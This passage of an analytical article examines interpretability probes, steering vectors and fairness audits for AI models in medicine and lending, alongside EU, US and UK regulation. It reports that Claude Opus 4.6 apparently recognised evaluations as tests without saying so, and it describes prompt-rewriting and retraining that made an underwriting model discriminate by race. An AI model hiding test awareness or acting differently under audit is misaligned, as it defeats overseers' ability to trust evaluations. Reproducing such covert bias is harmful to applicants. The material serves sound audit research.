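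| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the labelled concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a difference vector at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a difference vector at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The difference vectors are the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, and the table shows the strongest setting for each. Even the best result left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a tenth of full strength, the layer 23 vector corrected five cases and spoiled five, no better than a random direction. At half strength it beat a random direction, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before making the same comparison at full strength.

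The comparison also covers only hazardous cases. Steering a model towards warnings could increase false alarms on the 256 harmless cases, which would matter to any clinic using the model.

The autoencoder result is hard to interpret. About 1,455 of the 16,384 features were active on an average token, which is not very sparse. Oddly, no output changed even when the researchers altered random features. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but it would be worth checking that the intervention took effect at all.

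Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output. This figure overstates the gap because it subtracts a recall of 45% from an AUROC of 98%, and the two measure different things. The recall was also underestimated, because their keyword search missed some of the warnings in the model's answers. A better search raised the measured recall to 73%.

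The probe's score may partly reflect where the cases came from. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A detector that recognised only the source of a case would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe scored 0.954 as early as layer 3, which is another reason to suspect that simple features of the text explain much of the result.

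A similar experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-8B declines questions that have no answer, such as requests to predict the future. It used 2,338 answerable and 1,031 unanswerable questions. A probe at the last token of the question distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. The model, however, declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so whether a question had an answer made little difference to whether the model declined it. Here too, the two groups came from different sources, so the probe may partly have detected the style of the questions. A small language model judged which responses were refusals, so both refusal rates are somewhat uncertain.

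A firm can still act on a probe's score without changing the model's activations. For example, its software could withhold an answer and send the question to a person whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Basu and colleagues recommend using probes this way, as independent monitors. This will also withhold some correct answers, so the choice of threshold matters as much as it does for review.

### What the rules ask for

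In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics, and gives rejected applicants a right to the reasons. Matched pairs test directly for such discrimination. A lender might use activations to help check the reasons a model gives, but could not give an applicant a probe's score as a reason.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Article 10 calls for measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases as part of data governance. Article 14 requires human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance, which a well-tested detector could help them do.

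In 2022, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority published DP5/22, a paper on AI in finance. It repeats the UK government's principles that AI should be fair and appropriately transparent and explainable, but as a discussion paper it imposes no requirements. The PRA's SS1/23, on model risk, sets more specific expectations for banks, including independent validation of their models.

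None of these texts specifically requires evidence from activations. A lender could offer such evidence, but would have to show that the measurement is related to actual errors or decisions. Basu and colleagues argue that regulators should ask for proof that an interpretability tool helps people find and correct errors, instead of assuming that access to a model's internals is enough.

### Auditing internals when outputs are equal

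Tripathy and Buckmann want audits to go further than output tests. They suggest regulators could require AI vendors to add demographic difference vectors at the layers that most affect decisions, and to show that outcomes do not change systematically. They also propose testing whether a model stays fair when someone alters its prompt or retrains it.

An output test covers only some prompts, and it can mislead if the model behaves differently during an audit. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, descriptions of its activations indicated that it had recognised some tests as tests, although its output did not mention this. If a lending model could recognise a fairness test, equal outputs in that test would be weaker evidence that it treats applicants equally in actual use.

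Tripathy and Buckmann also tested whether a new prompt could make the underwriter's outputs unequal. They had a second model, Gemma 4 31B, repeatedly rewrite the underwriter's instructions to lower approvals for applicants with Black-associated names while keeping approvals for those with White-associated names roughly steady. They then tested the best prompt from each of four runs on 500 new pairs of applications.

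| Run | Does the prompt refer to names? | Approved, White-associated names | Approved, Black-associated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | yes | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | no | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | no | 19.6% | 17.8% |

None of the prompts mentions race, but the two with the largest gaps tell the model to consider the applicant's name. A lender should never use such an instruction, and a reviewer could spot it by reading the prompt. The third run is more worrying because its prompt used language about professional background and institutional standards that might pass an ordinary review, yet it produced a gap of 7.8 percentage points.

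The retraining experiment is weaker evidence of a hidden bias, because the training explicitly pushed approvals for Black-associated names towards zero. It created a large gap in approvals by changing just 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters, using 500 pairs of applications. Training the model in the same way to reject an arbitrary list of names would show how much of the effect depends on race.

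These experiments are also a reason not to require an internal audit. Both gaps were visible in the approval rates, so an auditor who tested enough prompts, and tested again after any retraining, could find them without reading activations. Such a test measures the legally relevant outcome, and it works on closed models if the auditor can submit applications.

A rule based on steering would be hard to apply fairly, because a vendor could pass by choosing a low strength and a regulator could make most models fail by choosing a high one. The rule would need the controls that the mortgage experiments lacked, namely a strength close to the natural difference and random vectors of the same length. Even with those controls, a pass would cover only the directions tested.

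Activations are more useful for deciding what to test next. If a small, natural-sized change along a race direction shifts the decision margin more than random changes do, an auditor has good reason to test more prompts, more names and applications close to the approval threshold. If those tests reveal unequal decisions, the lender must fix them. If they don't, the activation result is still a reason to repeat the tests whenever the prompt or model changes, but it is not enough to conclude that the lender has discriminated.
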